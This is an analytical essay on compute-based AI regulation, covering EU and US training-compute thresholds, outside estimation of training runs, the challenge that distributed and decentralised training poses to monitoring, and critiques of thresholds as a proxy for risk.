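A regulator who wants to examine the most capable models must first identify them, ideally before anyone uses them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares the inputs to AI that a regulator could monitor. Anyone can copy published data and algorithms almost for free, and talent is hard to measure. But chips are physical objects, and two people can't use the same capacity at the same time.

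Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make computing power a good target for regulation:

1. Large runs are easy to detect, because they take thousands of chips in data centres with heavy power and cooling equipment.
2. The owner of a chip can stop other people from using it.
3. Regulators can count chips and measure how fast each type works.
4. A few companies dominate the supply. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC relies on, and NVIDIA has over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs.

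Only the first of these depends mainly on coordination costs. Sastry and colleagues note that developers usually gather their chips in large data centres because communicating over distance is inefficient. If chips could work together just as efficiently when far apart, a large run would still need as many chips and as much power, but it wouldn't need a large site. The chips would still come from the same few factories and have owners and known peak rates.

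Some controls rely on coordination costs alone. Sastry and colleagues discuss physically limiting the links between chips, which would make very large runs impractical. The H800 is a partial test of this idea. Its slower links made it harder for DeepSeek to keep the chips busy, but the company still trained V3.

| Measure | What it mainly relies on | Effect of cheaper coordination |
|---|---|---|
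| Watching for large data centres | Coordination costs | Much weaker |
| Limiting the links between chips | Coordination costs | Much weaker |
| Checking the customers of cloud companies | Each large job having one provider | Somewhat weaker |
| Export controls on chips | The supply chain | Little change |
| Registering chips | The supply chain | Little change |

### Which models the laws cover

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The company behind such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. According to guidelines from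 the European Commission (2025), the Commission can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The table shows what each law counts. The EU details come from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), and the rest come from Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

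| Law | Threshold | Computation that counts | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Everything meant to improve the model before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning | The Commission can add models below the threshold |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | The strictest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
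| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | The original run plus later training or fine-tuning | Same revenue test as California |

None of these definitions mentions where the training takes place. If a developer does 6 × 10²⁵ operations at one site and 6 × 10²⁵ at another, the model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, and both state laws cover it.

An earlier American rule did depend on location. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and large computing clusters. It defined a large cluster as machines in a single data centre with a peak rate above 10²⁰ operations per second. A company that split the same chips between two data centres might have had no cluster to report, although it would still have had to report the model.

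Responsibility is harder to assign when many parties train a model together. SB 53 applies to anyone who "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That clearly covers a company with several data centres, but in a run by hundreds of volunteers it could mean the organisers or every participant. Either way, a group without revenue would be exempt from the strictest duties.

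New York's original law instead defined large developers as those that spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A spending test includes overhead that a count of operations mostly leaves out, because developers pay for chips even while the chips wait for data. If two developers do the same training at 20% and 40% utilisation, their operation counts are the same, but the first uses twice as much chip time.

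Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, that developers repeat it many times, and that the known relationship between compute and performance applies to pre-training. They wrote this in May 2024, before developers began to use much more reinforcement learning. A count that excludes reinforcement learning could now miss a substantial part of a model's training compute.

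### Estimating a run from outside

A developer can count operations directly from the model's size and the number of tokens. An outsider who knows only the hardware has to estimate:

training FLOP = chips × peak rate × time × utilisation.

If 50,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, ran at that rate for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), they would do 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The actual total depends on how much time the chips lose to waiting and data transfers, which an outsider can't see.

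| Utilisation | Total after 90 days (FLOP) | Days to reach 10²⁵ | Days to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 10²⁶ | 12 | 116 |
| 40% | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 6 | 58 |

The run crosses the American threshold within 90 days only if utilisation is above about 26%. The utilisation figures in both rows are within the range measured on real clusters. At either utilisation, this cluster would pass the EU's threshold in less than two weeks.

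A chip's peak rate depends on the number format it uses, which adds another uncertainty to outside estimates of training compute. DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train V3. An outsider who knew the chip-hours and assumed 40% utilisation would estimate 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the 16-bit peak rate and 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the 8-bit rate.

Developers can also disagree about which operations to count. The Commission's guidelines let developers track the use of their chips or calculate operations from the model's design, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. These methods can give different totals if a developer recomputes activations to save memory. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the arithmetic from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token, so counting the repeated operations would increase the total by a third.

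Hooker argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that such gaps in the definition create loopholes, and that governments need to specify the measure much more clearly. Heim and Koessler reply that the exact method isn't critical while training computation grows about fourfold a year. They are probably right about the largest runs. Grok 4 used about five times the American threshold and fifty times the EU's, so a twofold error wouldn't change its status. But for models close to a threshold, whether the law applies depends on the definition.

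A regulator can't tell what a data centre's chips are doing just by counting them. The same chips may run finished models, carry out experiments or work on several training runs. Sastry and colleagues therefore say that a regulator also needs reports from the data centre's owner. Without them, the regulator can work out only an upper limit on the size of a run from the hardware.

Each new generation of chips also reduces the number needed to reach a fixed threshold. At 40% utilisation, a three-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 100,000 A100s, 32,000 H100s or 13,000 GB200s. Meta's site can supply 1,800 watts per chip. At that rate, 13,000 GB200s need about 23 megawatts, less than a sixth of the site's power. Colossus 2 could reach the threshold in about two days.

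### Does dispersed training make large runs harder to see?

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of training that policy debates often confuse. It calls a training run "distributed" if one organisation coordinates chips at several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and "decentralised" if a community supplies the chips and no organisation is in charge. No training system was fully decentralised when the paper was written, but some developers were aiming for it.

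Both kinds of training weaken rules that focus on sites. A regulator who tracks only the largest data centres may miss a run that uses several smaller ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that most proposals for monitoring and enforcement assume large, identifiable data centres, and calls this assumption "increasingly fragile". It warns that within a decade, authorities could lose the ability to physically detect leading runs if dispersed training keeps scaling up.

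Customer checks have a similar weakness. Several proposals would require cloud companies to verify the identity of anyone who rents enough chips to train a powerful model. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* observes that checking every customer would be a huge burden, so the proposals apply only above a certain amount of computation. A provider that supplies only part of a training run may not see enough computation to trigger a check. Kryś and colleagues think low-communication training makes it more feasible to avoid checks deliberately in this way, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try.

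Decentralised training also makes a run harder to stop. A court or regulator can order a data centre's operator to shut down a centralised run, but a fully decentralised run has no single operator to order. It can also continue when some of its machines leave.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an even more sceptical view from Mueller, who regards AI computing as "just distributed computing". He thinks governing it would require total control over the world's distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best.

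This goes too far, at least for the largest models. Kryś and colleagues themselves stress that low-communication training changes how developers can use chips but doesn't reduce the number they need. At the efficiency of Meta's GB200 site, a three-month run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 4.6 gigawatts. If the run were split equally across eight sites, each would need almost 600 megawatts, nearly four times the supply of Meta's site. A run of that size would therefore be visible even if it were split this way.

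Each site would also need fast internal links and enough memory for a complete copy of the model. The largest cloud companies can adopt any new method that helps smaller developers, too. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect these companies to keep their lead and export controls on chips to remain relevant for the foreseeable future.

Decentralised runs are still well below the legal thresholds. Covenant-72B's training compute was about a sixteenth of the EU's threshold and less than a hundredth of the American one. Money is one obstacle to reaching them. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most prominent companies in the field had raised about $145 million between them. Renting enough H100s for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost about $245 million at September 2024 prices.

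Volunteers could in principle supply more. At its peak, Folding@home, a project that studies proteins on volunteers' computers, had about 280,000 GPUs and a combined rate of more than 10¹⁸ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a pool with that peak rate would reach the EU's threshold in about nine and a half months and the American threshold in about eight years. Kryś and colleagues warn that figures from protein research don't apply directly to AI, and 40% would be very hard to achieve over home internet connections.

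The sceptics have a stronger case for models near the American threshold. A cluster of 13,000 GB200 chips is no longer unusual, so a regulator can't identify a training run of that size from the size of the building, even if all the chips are in one place. Faster chips created this problem, and dispersed training makes it worse.

Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty, since chips almost anywhere can generate the answers used for training. Both state laws count later training towards a model's total compute, so they include the work that is easiest to spread out. Kryś and colleagues also expect post-training to suit dispersed computing particularly well.

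### Ways to monitor dispersed runs

The most direct response is to count chips by developer instead of by site. A regulator would add up the chips a company owns or rents, wherever they are, and ask the company to report its large runs. This solves much of the problem for a distributed run, because one organisation pays for the chips and knows the total. It depends on honest reporting, but Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could also report their large customers. The regulator could then compare the two sets of figures.

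For rented chips, these reports have to cover several providers at once. Kryś and colleagues say a run divided among cloud companies will be hard to recognise unless the companies share information. But records of computing use can reveal trade secrets or private activity, and a central store of them would be an attractive target for thieves. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing and consumer hardware, and developing methods that let a provider confirm a fact about a job without revealing the job's contents.

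Another proposal is an international registry of AI chips, which would let authorities track who owns them. Few companies make these chips, so registration could start at the factory, and it would work equally well for chips in one building or fifty. Authorities could use the registry to see who is capable of a large training run, but not whether one is taking place. A registry that left out consumer hardware would also miss volunteers who train models on their own gaming computers.

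*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes international limits on AI development, triggered mainly by the number of operations used in training. It adds that regulators need to consider properties of a cluster such as the bandwidth between its chips to judge how large a model it can train. This is sensible because two clusters with the same number of chips can do very different amounts of work. But a limit that assumes today's coordination costs would become too generous as better training methods lower them.

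Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could focus more on memory speed and the network inside each server. Low-communication training reduces the need for fast links between sites, but it still depends on fast memory and fast links within each site. Controls on these features would therefore remain more effective than controls on long-distance networking.

None of these measures fully solves the problem of a decentralised run with no one in charge. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether such runs are good or bad overall. Decentralised runs could use private data that owners won't give to an AI company, and could reduce the power of a few large firms. If decentralised models stay far enough behind the leading ones for society to prepare its defences, governments may not need to intervene.

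### Capability that the thresholds miss

Even an exact count of operations is an imperfect measure of danger. Hooker argues that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that governments have never justified choosing a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations over any other. Better data, better training methods and extra computation after training can all make a small model as capable as an older, larger one. Hooker points out that Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon-180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters.

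That comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem for laws that count operations. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, whereas Falcon-180B used about 3.5 trillion. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, Falcon took about five times as much computation, although it has about 22 times as many parameters. It is still a serious error for a threshold if the weaker model used five times as much computation as the stronger one. DeepSeek's V3 is also a problem for the EU's threshold. It was among the strongest open models when it appeared in December 2024, but its pre-training used only about a third of the computation needed to reach the threshold.

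Heim and Koessler accept that computation is a crude proxy for risk, but they want regulators to use it only as a first filter. A model that crosses the threshold would face closer examination, and the results would determine what its developer has to do. They consider computation the best filter available because it is cheap to measure, outsiders can check it, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them until the model exists. Heim and Koessler also say that Hooker misrepresents how existing rules use thresholds.

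The AI Act partly supports their reading. The Commission can classify a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold, so it could have classified a model like V3 this way. But the Commission has to learn about the model first, and a filter is supposed to help it do that.

Thresholds may also encourage developers to do more with less computation. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues this and notes that smaller companies and universities already have strong reasons to economise. Sastry and colleagues agree that regulation could add to the incentive but think it would make little difference, because computation is already so expensive. They also distinguish reaching a given level of ability, which gets cheaper every year, from building the most capable model, which has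 so far kept getting more expensive. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* likewise argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most computation.

This is a good reason to use thresholds to find the newest dangers, but a weaker reason to rely on them for older ones. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP turns out to have a dangerous ability, better methods will eventually produce the same ability with 10²⁵ FLOP.

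Regulators can change the thresholds, but it isn't obvious whether they should lower them because algorithms are improving or raise them because more models are covered. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Under the AI Act, the Commission must adjust its threshold when necessary as algorithms and hardware improve, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, the National Law Review reports.

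Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed percentile of the models released each year. This would keep the regulator's workload under control, but a developer couldn't be sure in advance whether the law would cover its model, because that would depend on what its competitors released. The covered models would also be the most extreme of their year, but not necessarily dangerous. Hooker's other proposal, an index that combines several measures of risk, deals with the second problem but gives up the simplicity that makes computation attractive as a measure.

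Computation used after training is harder to account for in the laws. Ord (2025) estimates in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a tenfold increase in the computation a model uses to answer a question is worth about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training compute. By this estimate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much computation per answer would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its training compute would be far below every legal threshold, but it would be as capable as a model well above them.

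Ord notes that many methods stop improving long before that point. At Erdil's estimate of $1.31 per million tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, a 10,000-token answer costs about 1.3 cents, and one that uses 10,000 times as much computation costs $131. That is too expensive for everyday questions but cheap for a few important ones, including harmful ones. Serving large numbers of users at this level would require a great many chips, which regulators could monitor, but a small number of dangerous uses would not require many.

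At present, a model is either above or below the threshold for all users. If the threshold also counted the computation used to produce answers, the same model could be legal for one user and restricted for another, depending on how long each lets it reason. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP for models whose training lets them benefit from long reasoning. He acknowledges that this would be more complicated and have less clear boundaries. It would also cover far more models, probably including most large reasoning models.

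Researchers haven't settled these disagreements. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some support compute thresholds, some want to abandon them, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. It also mentions thresholds based on the developer instead of the model. California and New York already use a version of these, based on revenue. Revenue tests make it easy to find the companies with the most chips, however those companies divide their training, but would miss a small developer that built a dangerous model cheaply.
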